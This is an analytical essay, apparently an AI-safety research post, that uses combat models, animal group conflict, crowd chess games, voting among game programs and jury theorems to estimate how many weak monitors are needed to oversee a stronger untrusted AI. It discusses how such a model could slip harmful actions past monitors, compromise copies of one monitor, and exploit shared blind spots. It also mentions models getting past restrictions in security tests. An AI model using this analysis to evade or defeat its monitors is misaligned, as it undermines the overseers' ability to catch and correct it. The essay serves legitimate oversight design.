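A computer game avoids some of the problems with historical records, because the designers fix each soldier's strength and an experimenter can rerun a battle with only one thing changed. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) used the strategy game Age of Empires II to set small armies of strong infantry against larger armies of weaker infantry, on open ground and on maps broken up by obstacles. The strong soldiers did better on the maps with obstacles than on open ground.

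The experimenters then staged battles between two species of live ants. Australian meat ants are large and fight well individually, while Argentine ants, an invasive species, are small and numerous. Fewer meat ants died in arenas with obstacles on the floor than in bare arenas.

Lanchester's reasoning predicts this. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes the same two extremes in fights between animal groups: a series of duels, and ganging up on isolated enemies. Obstacles make a fight more like a series of duels because fewer attackers can reach the same opponent at once.

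The experiments show the direction of the effect but don't supply an exponent that would carry over to another setting. Meat ant deaths are also only one side's losses. Still, I put more weight on this result than on most of the historical fits, because the same two kinds of soldier fought on both kinds of ground, so a change in their quality can't easily explain the difference.

It may also help explain where invasive ants succeed. Cleared land is flatter and barer than native bush, so clearing the bush could favour the species that relies on numbers.

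### When a larger group sends fewer fighters

The evidence so far counts only the units that join the fight. In *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026) examined why some members of a group might not join. They first reviewed 33 studies of conflict between groups of animals, including wolves, lions, hyenas and several primates. In 25 of the studies, the larger group won more often than chance would predict. Seven found no detectable effect of size, and one, on vervet monkeys, found that the smaller group won more often.

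In a review of 33 studies, larger groups had the advantage in 80% of those on territorial fights and 69% of those on fights over a particular resource, such as a fruiting tree. Losing territory hurts every member of a group for a long time, so they all have a reason to join in, which may explain the difference. But with so few studies, the difference could easily be chance. The review also counts each study as a single yes or no, so it can't show how much a given numerical advantage helped.

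The vervets were the exception, so the researchers studied them more closely in a South African reserve. Larger groups spread out over more ground. The researchers sorted spread into categories from under 20 metres to over 100, and estimated that ten extra monkeys multiplied the odds that a group would fall into a wider category by about 4.5 in summer and about seven in winter.

Spread-out groups tended to lose. A group one category less spread out than an otherwise equal rival would win about 63% of the time, with a plausible range of 53% to 72%. The data come from only four groups, and the reported effects are for spread, season and vegetation, so the apparent effect of spread might be due to something else related to size. The researchers advise caution and say they use the field data mainly to motivate their mathematical model.

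In the model, food comes in patches, and a group too large for one patch has to spread over several. When a rival group appears, distant monkeys must leave their own food and travel to join the fight. If the group wins, all its members share the patch equally, including those who stayed away, so each monkey's share shrinks as the group grows. A monkey is less likely to join when its expected share is small compared with what it loses by going. The number of fighters therefore rises with group size at first and then falls, so a very large group can put fewer animals into the fight than a smaller one.

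Only the model shows coordination problems cancelling the advantage of size. The field data show only that larger groups were more spread out and that spread-out groups lost more often. The model's result also depends heavily on members sharing the food equally. If dominant animals could keep the food for themselves, or if those who stayed away from the fight got nothing, members would have more reason to fight and the upper limit on useful size would disappear.

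Free riding is the usual explanation for why large groups underperform, but the researchers think theorists have overemphasized it. A monkey 100 metres away that doesn't arrive in time may not be free riding. In other species, neither free riding nor distance is the main explanation. Among black-and-white colobus monkeys, the result depends on the dominant male's body size, and among Verreaux's sifakas, a kind of lemur, medium-sized groups win most often.

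The measured exponent depends on how many of a group's members join the fight. Suppose the animals that arrive fight under the square law, but their number grows only with the square root of the group's size. Doubling the group then brings 41% more fighters and doubles the group's strength instead of quadrupling it. A researcher who counted the whole group, rather than the animals at the fight, would measure a linear law. Historical estimates have the same weakness where the records include troops who never came within range.

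### Hidden opponents

Concealment changes the exponent for one side only. In 1962 Deitchman published a model of guerrilla warfare in which hidden guerrillas aim at soldiers in the open, while the soldiers can only fire into the area where the guerrillas might be. The soldiers' numbers keep an exponent of 2, but the guerrillas' numbers get an exponent of 1 because the guerrillas face only unaimed fire.

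That sounds like good news for the larger, exposed force, but its fire is much less effective. Suppose one soldier's fire removes one hidden guerrilla at a thousandth of the rate at which that guerrilla removes soldiers. In the smooth equations the two sides break even when the number of soldiers squared is 2,000 times the number of guerrillas:

| Guerrillas | Soldiers needed to break even | Soldiers per guerrilla |
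|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 141 | 14 |
| 40 | 283 | 7 |

A force therefore needs the most soldiers per guerrilla when it faces a single hidden one. Finding that guerrilla would help far more than adding soldiers, because a force that could aim as well as its opponent would need only about one soldier per guerrilla.

The RAND report predicts that AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. ScienceBlog describes the report's "fog of war machines" as software that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, so extra computing power doesn't guarantee an answer in time. A searcher also can't analyse information it never received, however intelligent it is. Searchers may still do well in practice, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be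 manageable in most others.

### Who has to attack

Military planners have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Under the square law, this implies that position and preparation make each defender nine times as effective as an attacker of equal quality, compared with only three times under the linear law. So when the exponent is low, even a modest defensive advantage can take many attackers to overcome.

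Similarly, when a vervet group competes far from its core area, fewer of its members take part and the group is less likely to win.

A defender can also succeed without destroying the attacker. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2019) argues that numbers and effectiveness are not the only important influences on a battle, and that another is how many losses each side will tolerate. In MacKay's battle of 200 reds against 100 greens, red wins if both sides fight to the end. But if red gives up after losing 20% of its force and green after losing 30%, red gives up first, when green has lost 28%.

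This may be why outnumbered defenders have done well in the air. Over Britain in 1940, over Vietnam and in the Falklands, the defenders achieved their aims without having to destroy the attacking air force. The air exponents also fit a difference between attack and defence, though two campaigns are very little evidence. The Luftwaffe over Britain and the Americans for most of the Pacific war were on the offensive, and both had an exponent of 1.3. This may be because the attacker decides how much fighting there will be. Sending more raiders leads to more encounters, but adding defenders doesn't give the raiders any more reason to come.

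Germany in 1944 is the awkward case, because the Luftwaffe was defending its own country and lost. It had to stop the American bombers, so its fighters had to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that they carried heavy cannon to shoot down the bombers and armour to survive the bombers' guns, which made them sluggish. The lighter American escorts had to deal only with these fighters and found them easy targets.

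## Does overseeing a stronger AI resemble a battle or a game?

Having more soldiers helps an army because losses accumulate. Losses don't accumulate in monitoring, because a monitor that misses a harmful action can still read the next one, and blocking an action doesn't make the untrusted model any less capable.

### Where the combat analogy fails

Suppose the odds are q to 1 that an untrusted model gets a given action past any single monitor. If N monitors read the action and make independent mistakes, then

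chance that all N miss it = (q/(q+1))ᴺ

The same formula gives a strong soldier's chance of beating N weak ones who attack one at a time, so it takes as many soldiers as monitors to reach the same odds. If the stronger AI has an 800-point Elo lead, it takes 70 monitors to make detection more likely than not, and 463 to make it 99% likely. Soldiers attacking together would need only 12 and 32 for the same odds, but a monitor is no more likely to spot a problem in an action when other monitors are reading it too.

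Monitoring is therefore much closer to the linear law than to the square law. Even the linear law overstates the benefit of adding monitors, because false alarms also add up. If each monitor independently flags 1% of harmless actions, a group of 70 will flag about half of them.

If an untrusted model could disable monitors or win them over, the overseeing side would lose monitors as an army loses soldiers in battle. Having many monitors would then offer little protection if they were copies of one model, since whatever worked on one would probably work on all of them.

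Overseers do gain something from keeping all their monitors, because every monitor can check every step of a long plan. Checking more of what the model does can replace many extra monitors. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and each monitor has an independent 1-in-101 chance of catching it at each step. Seven monitors are then as likely to catch the plan as 70 monitors checking a single step.

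Lanchester's square law also assumes that each side can find the other, but a harmful action may be hidden among a huge number of harmless ones. More monitors help at first, because twice as many can read twice as many actions. Once the monitors have read every action, a harmful one goes unnoticed only if the monitor that read it didn't understand what it does, so the models' capability then matters more than the number of monitors.

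A single event can also settle the contest, whereas an army can lose several fights and still win the campaign. If one detection is enough for the overseers, that favours numbers, because any monitor in the group can supply it. If one undetected success is enough for the untrusted model, that favours quality, because the model needs only one action that none of the monitors understands. The balance depends on how many successes the model needs and how many catches the company tolerates before shutting it down. If the monitors catch 90% of harmful actions, the model's chance of succeeding is:

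| | Shutdown at the first catch | Shutdown at the third catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model needs one success | 10% | 27% |
| Model needs three successes | 0.1% | 0.9% |

A company that thought the first two catches were false alarms might well wait for a third before acting. So a group of monitors that raises many false alarms can do harm even when it catches more, because people get used to ignoring it.

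The overseers' biggest advantage is that they decide which files, tools and networks the model can use. In the ant experiments, obstacles helped the stronger fighters by keeping the crowd from reaching them. Monitors don't have this problem, because as many of them as the computing budget allows can read the same text without getting in one another's way.

Overseers can also rule out actions that are too hard to judge. This makes up for the monitors' low quality and can help far more than adding monitors. If a restriction cuts the model's lead from 800 points to 400, the number of monitors needed for an even chance of detection falls from 70 to 8. But the model can then do less useful work. The advantage also lasts only while the restrictions hold, and OpenAI's models got past theirs during the summer's security tests.

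### Many simple AIs against one advanced AI

In 2024 Gianluca Calcagni, a software consultant, proposed a model of quantity against quality that involves no casualties. Rival owners have AIs that serve them faithfully and try to steal coins from one another, where a coin stands for any asset worth having. One owner has N simple AIs, each with a chance p of stealing one coin in a round. The other has a single advanced AI with a chance q of stealing C coins. (This q is a probability, unlike the quality ratio used elsewhere.) On average the simple AIs take Np coins and the advanced one takes Cq, so

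numbers win when N is much larger than Cq/p

and quality wins when C is much larger than Np/q. If each simple AI succeeds 10% of the time, and the advanced one succeeds 90% of the time and takes 100 coins, the two sides break even at 900 simple AIs. This is the linear law again, because doubling what the advanced AI takes doubles the number of simple ones needed to match it.

"Much larger" matters because averages don't show how much results vary by chance. If the 900 simple AIs succeed independently, they will take between 72 and 108 coins in about 95% of rounds, while the advanced AI takes either 100 or none. Calcagni points out that a few strong AIs can therefore win with one lucky strike, whereas a crowd wears its opponent down steadily. In oversight, one success may be enough, which would make the lucky strike more dangerous.

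The model leaves out the cost of running the AIs. It also assumes that owners can easily detect a theft and react to it, which is the bigger problem for oversight because overseers may not notice what a stronger AI is doing. Calcagni warns that advanced AIs would do better with hidden information because they could set complex traps, although simple AIs would still be useful as scouts. The break-even number of 900 is therefore probably too low for any contest in which the more capable side can hide its actions.

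### Crowds against chess champions

Overseeing a stronger AI is more like a crowd playing chess against a champion than like a battle. The crowd loses no players, everyone can see the whole position, and a single mistake can decide the game. A draw also counts as success for the crowd, because it stops the champion from winning.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's best chess player, played White against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves over the internet. The game went at one move a day, and Black played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

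Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an earlier crowd of internet voters in 1996. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, attributes the 1999 crowd's much better result to coordination. Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, set up a discussion forum and appointed four young players to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the best ideas from the forum and from outside grandmasters into a public tree of possible moves and replies. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 18th, her choice won the vote by 43% to 35%, although the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

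The thousands of votes therefore reflected far fewer separate judgements. One voter, a decent club player, commented on Nielsen's essay that by move 18 it was obvious whose moves would win the vote, so there was little point in reading the other advisers. Kasparov thought he was really playing against Krush's management team. Krush replied that many other people had shaped her advice. Nielsen thinks she chose well because she knew more of their ideas than stronger players did.

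The best players on the World's side weren't far behind Kasparov, either. Another of Nielsen's commenters put Kasparov 300 to 400 Elo points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who sent her ideas. By the Elo formula, Khalifman would have scored about 30% against Kasparov on his own. The commenter added that slow games narrow these gaps, since everyone has time to consult books and try out moves on a real board.

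Bad voters did surprisingly little damage. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got 10%. But bad votes tend to scatter. If 5,000 people vote in a position with 30 possible moves, and half of them choose at random, each move gets about 83 random votes. The other half can split evenly between two sensible moves and still give each one 1,250. Monitors voting on whether an action is harmful don't have this protection, because there are only two verdicts and every mistaken vote counts towards the same wrong one.

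Even in chess, many players in a crowd can make the same mistake. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drew a six-and-a-half-week game against 143,000 people on Chess.com (Michigan Public, 2025). On the fifth move, 35% of the crowd's votes went to a natural-looking move that would have lost a piece for nothing. It fell only about 700 votes short of being chosen, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

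Five coaches also helped this crowd by analysing the game. One of them, Dane Mattson, said the team became more organised after the opening and started looking for moves that might defeat it. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* credits both the crowd and its advisers with solid, accurate play. The crowd sometimes outdid its coaches. The team felt demoralised when the vote chose its 12th move, and Carlsen was pleased, but he later decided the move was good.

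On average, only 11% of the people who had joined voted on each move. The crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move. Some voters may have used chess programs, which now play better than any person even on a phone. A few good suggestions from a program could have helped more than thousands of unaided votes, so the draw is weaker evidence for crowds than it looks. However, many people voted for a move that loses a piece, which suggests that many weren't checking their moves with a program.

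Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, lists three other games of this kind. Carlsen drew with the readers of a Norwegian news site in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a team from across Norway in 2014. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Including the games from 1996, 1999 and 2025, the crowds lost four and drew two. That is the score expected of a single player rated about 280 Elo points below the opponent. Six games under different rules can't show how the result depends on the size of the crowd, but they do show that tens of thousands of people can lose to one player.

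### Voting among game programs

Computer programs make better test subjects than crowds because an experimenter can replay the same contest a thousand times. In *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues describe a system in which four programs vote on each move in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They tested the group, and three of its members individually, in 1,000-game matches against the fourth member, Gekisashi. The group won 73% of its games. Bonanza, the best member, won 62%, and the other two won 37% and 36%. The group was therefore about 90 Elo points stronger than Bonanza, even though two of the voters were much weaker than Bonanza.

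In October 2010 the full system beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the top female players. It was the first time a machine had beaten a professional at shogi in a public game. Hoki and colleagues expected voting to have a second advantage against human opponents, because a player who has found one program's weakness can't use it to win if the other programs don't share it. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues also found that three programs voting together played better than any of them did alone.

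Copies of a single program gain less. Touma, Endo and colleagues (2012), in *Leader Determining Method in Consultation Algorithm*, report an experiment by Takeshi Ito, who turned Bonanza into many different players by adding random noise to its scores for positions. Groups of these players then voted on moves against the original Bonanza, with the following results:

| Number of voters | Win rate with noise worth a quarter of a pawn | Win rate with noise worth a pawn |
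|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 33% |
| 4 | 52% | 42% |
| 8 | 54% | 46% |
| 16 | 58% | 51% |

The right-hand column directly measures how many weaker players equal one stronger one. A player with a pawn's worth of noise loses about two games for each one it wins, and it took 16 such players to match the stronger one. Under the linear law, two would have been enough. Taken at face value, these results imply a numbers exponent of about a quarter, well below the 0.7 that Hartley estimated for real battles. The comparison is rough, since a game consists of many moves and a battle isn't a series of votes, but it shows that offsetting a small gap in skill can take many weaker players.

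The copies share Bonanza's knowledge and its errors. Voting cancels much of the noise, so a large enough group recovers the original's judgement, but voting adds no new knowledge that would make the group much better than the original. No group of copies in Ito's experiment won more than 58% of its games.

Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010), in *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*, went further and removed the players' knowledge of shogi altogether. They made a version of Bonanza score positions at random, then had groups of these players vote on moves in games against a single one. Groups of four, eight and 16 won 56.5%, 67.9% and 71.2% of their games. Voting could still help because the players looked several moves ahead. The highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the players leaned towards moves that left them with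 many options and their opponents with few, which is usually a good idea in shogi.

Voting strengthened the players' preference for one opening move. A single player chose the most popular opening move 12.6% of the time, but that move was chosen in 30% of simulated votes with 16 voters and 88% with 256. Voting would have strengthened a preference for a bad move in the same way. Groups that used a real evaluation of the position won less than 60% of their games, so Obata and colleagues infer that voting adds less as the evaluation gets more accurate.

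### When diversity beats strength

If copies of a program share its errors, a group of different programs might do better even when most of them are weaker. *Multi-agent Team Formation* (Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe) tested this with programs that play Go on a small board. One team had six copies of the strongest program, Fuego, and the other had Fuego, two weaker versions of it and three different programs. In some conditions, the diverse team did better against Fuego than the copies did. *A Detailed Analysis of a Multi-agent Diverse Team* (Marcolino, Zhang and colleagues), a longer account of the experiments, reports an improvement of up to 18.7% over Fuego alone and 11% over the copies. The lead over the copies depended on the set-up, and in some cases it was too small to rule out chance.

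The usual theory of voting predicts the opposite. Fuego found the best move in 52% of test positions, and the weakest program, GnuGo, found it in 26%. If every program's mistakes were independent, six copies of Fuego would find the best move 87% of the time, compared with 71% for the diverse team. But the copies tended to misjudge the same positions, so their mistakes weren't independent. On average, 4.4 of the six copies voted for the winning move, compared with 3.5 of the six different programs.

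The researchers prove that a diverse team can beat copies of its best member only if some other member does better than the best one in at least one kind of position. In their example with four positions and five players, the best players choose the right move in three positions and the others in two, but a different three of the five choose it in each position. The majority is therefore always right, whereas any number of copies of a best player always fail in the same position. The Go programs met this condition. Each of Fuego's five partners appeared to do better than Fuego in 17% to 26% of the 100 positions tested, although the difference was statistically clear in only 6% to 12%.

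*The power of teams that disagree* (Marcolino, Xu and colleagues, 2015) proves that a diverse team does better as the number of possible actions grows. This puts monitors that vote only "harmful" or "harmless" at a disadvantage, because a vote can't have fewer than two options.

### Finding the good move and recognising it

Chao Zhang, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, picked out moves on which the diverse team helped. The researchers then had each program play the same positions 100 times and calculated how often each team would choose the better of two candidate moves. In one game the results were:

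| Move | GnuGo alone | Fuego alone | Six copies of Fuego | Six different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| 23 | 0% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 45 | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| 63 | 100% | 53% | 63% | 88% |
| 75 | 0% | 22% | 23% | 45% |

These positions illustrate how diversity can help, but they don't show how often it does. On move 11, GnuGo always found the better move, but the team usually outvoted it. On move 63, GnuGo was right again, and most of the others usually agreed with it. Extra members add very little unless someone on the team can find the good move and the rest can recognise it.

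The World's game against Kasparov shows both kinds of failure. On move 10, Krush found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and after much discussion it won 53% of the vote. On move 35, nobody on the World's side noticed a move that would probably have saved the game. On move 54, one adviser recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose move led to a forced loss. Chess programs might have settled the disagreement, but in 1999 they gave worthless advice in that type of position.

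For monitors, finding the good move means seeing why an action is harmful, and recognising it means telling that warning from a false alarm. A majority vote would have rejected GnuGo's good suggestion on move 11. A rule that acts on any single flag would have accepted it, but GnuGo misses the best move in about three-quarters of positions, so the same rule would also have accepted many bad suggestions. If a monitor gives its reasons, the others can check them, much as the World's voters could use Krush's tree of moves and replies to check her recommendations.

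A weaker player can recognise a good move suggested by a stronger one. Hoki and colleagues trace majority voting to an earlier system called 3-Hirn, in which two programs each suggested a move and a person chose between them. The combination played better than either program, even when the person was the weakest player of the three.

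## How much does each extra monitor add?

A second monitor can help a great deal, but only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. How much it helps also depends on how the company combines the two monitors' outputs.

### When any single flag counts

Suppose each monitor catches 20% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and a flag from any one monitor is enough to raise an alert. With ten monitors that err independently,

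chance of catching a harmful action = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

chance of flagging a harmless action = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

These look like good terms until one counts the alerts. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones:

| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Ten monitors | 89 | about 95,600 | about 1,070 |

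At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 835 hours to review the alerts from one monitor and about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to review the alerts from all ten.

The last monitors added catch the fewest new harmful actions per false alarm. Of the 100 harmful actions, the first monitor catches 20, the second adds 16, and the tenth adds fewer than three, because the others have already caught most of the actions it can detect. But the tenth still adds more than 9,000 false alarms, almost as many as the first.

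A company could raise each monitor's threshold for flagging an action, so that the whole group flags no more harmless actions than one monitor did before. If the monitors' scores follow a bell curve, each of the ten would then catch only about 5% of harmful actions, and the group would catch 43%. That is twice what a single monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate, but less than half of the 89% from the simple calculation.

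### When the majority decides

Under majority vote, the group makes a mistake only if more than half of the monitors make it. The classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so more tosses make a correct majority more likely.

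If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, those figures drop to 25% and 2%, and they approach zero as more voters are added.

A monitor can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time but misses every harmful action. Each monitor therefore has to be right more than half the time on harmful and harmless actions separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about courts, where each judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The monitors in the example above fail this test because they catch only 20% of harmful actions, and a majority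 vote of eleven of them would catch 1.2%.

The remedy is to lower each monitor's threshold for voting "harmful". If the same monitors flagged 19% of harmless actions instead of 1%, each would catch 73% of harmful ones. That many false alarms would make a single monitor useless, but a majority vote of eleven would catch 95% of harmful actions and flag only 1% of harmless ones.

This won't always raise a monitor's chance of being right above one half, because some truths are too specific to recognise easily. In the encyclopedia's example, a panel of climate experts may easily see that temperatures will rise but struggle to see that the rise will be 2.3 degrees. A monitor has a similar problem if a harmful action has one damaging explanation and dozens of innocent ones.

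### Averaging the scores

Voting also discards information, because a monitor's vote counts the same whether its suspicion score is barely over the threshold or close to the maximum. Averaging the monitors' scores keeps that information.

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless actions scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful actions scatter around d with the same standard deviation. The distance d is the monitor's sensitivity. A monitor that catches 20% of harmful actions with a 1% false-alarm rate has a sensitivity of about 1.5. Averaging the scores of n independent monitors leaves the two centres d apart but shrinks the scatter around each to 1/√n. Measured against that smaller scatter,

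sensitivity of the group = d√n

To match a single monitor that is k times as sensitive, the group needs √n = k, so

weak monitors needed = k²

Nine monitors with a sensitivity of 1 therefore perform as well as one with a sensitivity of 3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one of the nine would catch 9% of harmful actions, and all nine together would catch 75%.

Extra numbers help far more under Lanchester's square law than they do with averaging. Under the square law, three ordinary soldiers match one who is nine times as effective, whereas averaging takes 81 monitors to match one that is nine times as sensitive. In the break-even rule, averaging has a numbers exponent of one half. The contrast depends partly on the choice of scale, though. Statisticians often measure evidence by the square of sensitivity, and on that scale doubling the number of monitors adds as much as doubling their quality, as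 in the linear law.

The number of monitors needed rises quickly as each one's sensitivity falls. To catch 99% of harmful actions while flagging only one harmless action in 10,000, a group needs a combined sensitivity of about 6. That takes 37 independent monitors if each has a sensitivity of 1, 147 if each has 0.5, or about 3,650 if each has 0.1.

Averaging is the best of these rules if every monitor detects a faint sign of the harm, but it does badly if only one monitor detects it. The table below covers groups of eleven monitors, with thresholds set so that each group flags 1% of harmless actions. In the middle column, every monitor has a sensitivity of 1.5. In the right-hand column, one monitor has a sensitivity of 5 to this kind of harm and the other ten have none.

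| Rule | Caught when all see a little | Caught when one sees clearly |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, chosen at random | 20% | 10% |
| Any one flag | 44% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 95% | 3% |
| Average score | 99.5% | 21% |

The right-hand column resembles move 11 of the Go game, where GnuGo's teammates usually outvoted it.

An experiment on people resembles the middle column. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, each member of a group of five or seven looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The groups did best under a simple majority rule and worse under rules that required a larger majority. Every member had some evidence, so the experiment couldn't show how a lone expert would fare.

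A company rarely knows in advance which column describes its monitors, but it can hedge with little loss in detection. It could raise an alert when the average score is high or when any single score is extremely high, splitting the 1% false-alarm rate equally between the two tests. The group would then catch 99% of harmful actions when every monitor picks up a weak signal, and more than 95% when only one picks up a strong signal.

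Averaging also works poorly when the monitors differ in quality and the company gives them equal weight. If one monitor has a sensitivity of 3 and another has a sensitivity of 1, their average score has a sensitivity of 2.8, which is worse than the stronger monitor alone. It takes three weak monitors alongside the strong one to get back to 3. The best weights are proportional to sensitivity, and with them a single weak monitor would raise the group's sensitivity slightly, to 3.2. But to set those weights, the company has to know how well each monitor catches harmful actions, and it may have few real examples to learn from.

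### Correlated errors

All of these figures assume that the monitors err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may not err independently even if they don't influence one another. They can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the others. A company therefore can't make its monitors independent just by keeping them apart, because they still read the same text and may have learned from much of the same data.

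Let c be the error correlation, the degree to which any two monitors make the same mistakes on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average score is then (1 + (n−1)c)/n instead of 1/n, so n monitors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)c)

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/c. If c = 0.1, ten monitors are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2, and a million are worth slightly less than ten. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for any set of sources whose estimates have related errors, and found that the limits tend to be "remarkably low".

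To close a k-fold gap in sensitivity, the effective number has to reach k². That is possible only if c is below 1/k², and then

weak monitors needed = k²(1 − c) / (1 − k²c)

| Gap in sensitivity | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 times | 9 | 10 | 16 | 81 | impossible |
| 5 times | 25 | 33 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
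| 10 times | 100 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A small increase in the correlation c can make a gap impossible to close. Closing a threefold gap takes 81 monitors at c = 0.1 and 801 at c = 0.11, and no number is enough at c = 0.12. Few companies could measure c that precisely, especially on harmful actions, which are rare. A company that estimated c at 0.10 when it was really 0.12 would buy 81 monitors and wrongly expect them to close the gap.

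Real correlations between AI models can be much higher than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models that answered the same questions. It found that they were worth 2.18 independent judges, and that adding more similar models could raise this to at most about 2.6. If the same limit applied to monitors' scores, no group of monitors could match a single monitor more than 1.6 times as sensitive as each member of the group.

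Reducing the correlation can therefore help more than adding any number of monitors. Twenty monitors with c = 0.1 have an effective number of 6.9. Doubling the group to 40 raises that to 8.2, while halving the correlation raises it to 10.3, more than an unlimited number of monitors could reach at the original correlation. According to the encyclopedia, Condorcet's assumptions come closest to the truth when each new member brings new information, for example by running an experiment, and they fail when each new member only interprets what the others have already seen. By that reasoning, a monitor that reads the untrusted model's internal activations should add more to a group of text-reading monitors than another text-reading one would, even if it is no more sensitive.

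Adding equally good monitors never lowers the effective number when their scores are averaged, but it can do harm when they vote. Kaniovski (2008) proves that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size, beyond which extra members help. A company that tested groups of three and five might see no benefit, or even harm, and wrongly conclude that a larger group would do no better.

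### Shared blind spots

A single figure for correlation can also hide what matters most, which is whether there are cases that mislead nearly everyone. Compare two groups that decide by majority vote:

- In group A, each monitor is right 80% of the time on half the cases and 60% on the rest. The error correlation is about 0.05.
- In group B, each monitor is right 60% of the time on nine cases in ten and 40% on the rest. The error correlation is about 0.015.

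Group B has the lower correlation, but only group A can become as reliable as the company likes. Group A's members are more often right than wrong in every kind of case, so the majority vote of a large enough group will almost always be right. In group B, adding members makes the majority vote more reliable on most cases but less reliable on the misleading tenth. A single member of group B is right 58% of the time, a majority vote of eleven members is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right 88% of the time. Adding more members brings this figure closer to 90% but never above it.

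Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic jury theorem, which they relate to earlier work by Krishna Ladha. They describe its conclusion as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem allows for cases in which voters are usually wrong, as long as their accuracy exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin.

A shared blind spot is the extreme case. If a share b of harmful actions gets past every monitor, no number of monitors can catch more than 1 − b of all harmful actions, whichever rule the company uses to combine them.

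This ceiling is hard to detect by testing small groups of monitors. Suppose again that each monitor catches 20% of harmful actions and that one flag is enough to catch an action, but that all the monitors miss the same 5%. Ten monitors would catch 86% of harmful actions, compared with 89% if their misses were independent, and it would take a large test to tell those figures apart. With 100 monitors, assuming independence would predict one miss in about five billion harmful actions, but the group would actually miss one in 20.

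Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether an object is a threat, a job much like a monitor's. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Every version was correct on more than 99% of a million test inputs, and six made no errors.

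Even so, eight of the 27 versions failed together on some inputs. If every version had failed on as many as 1% of inputs, and their errors had been independent, the chance of seeing at least one such input in the whole test would have been less than one in 5,000. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students' answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that the difficulty of a task can produce shared errors, even between people who have never spoken.

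According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more of the students' programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independent errors would have produced about 127. Programs written by AI show the same pattern. The blog describes a recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used coding agents from five companies to write 23 versions in each of three programming languages. Independent errors would have produced between six and 57 shared failures per language, but there were between 424 and 426. The similar totals suggest that many of the same inputs caused failures in all three languages.

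Both experiments used randomly generated inputs, so nobody was trying to make the programs fail. A capable opponent may look for blind spots, and those blind spots would then matter far more than their frequency in ordinary cases suggests.

### The price of numbers

A group of twenty monitors that each read every action is 4.5 times as sensitive as one monitor if their errors are independent, but only 2.6 times as sensitive if their errors are correlated at c = 0.1.

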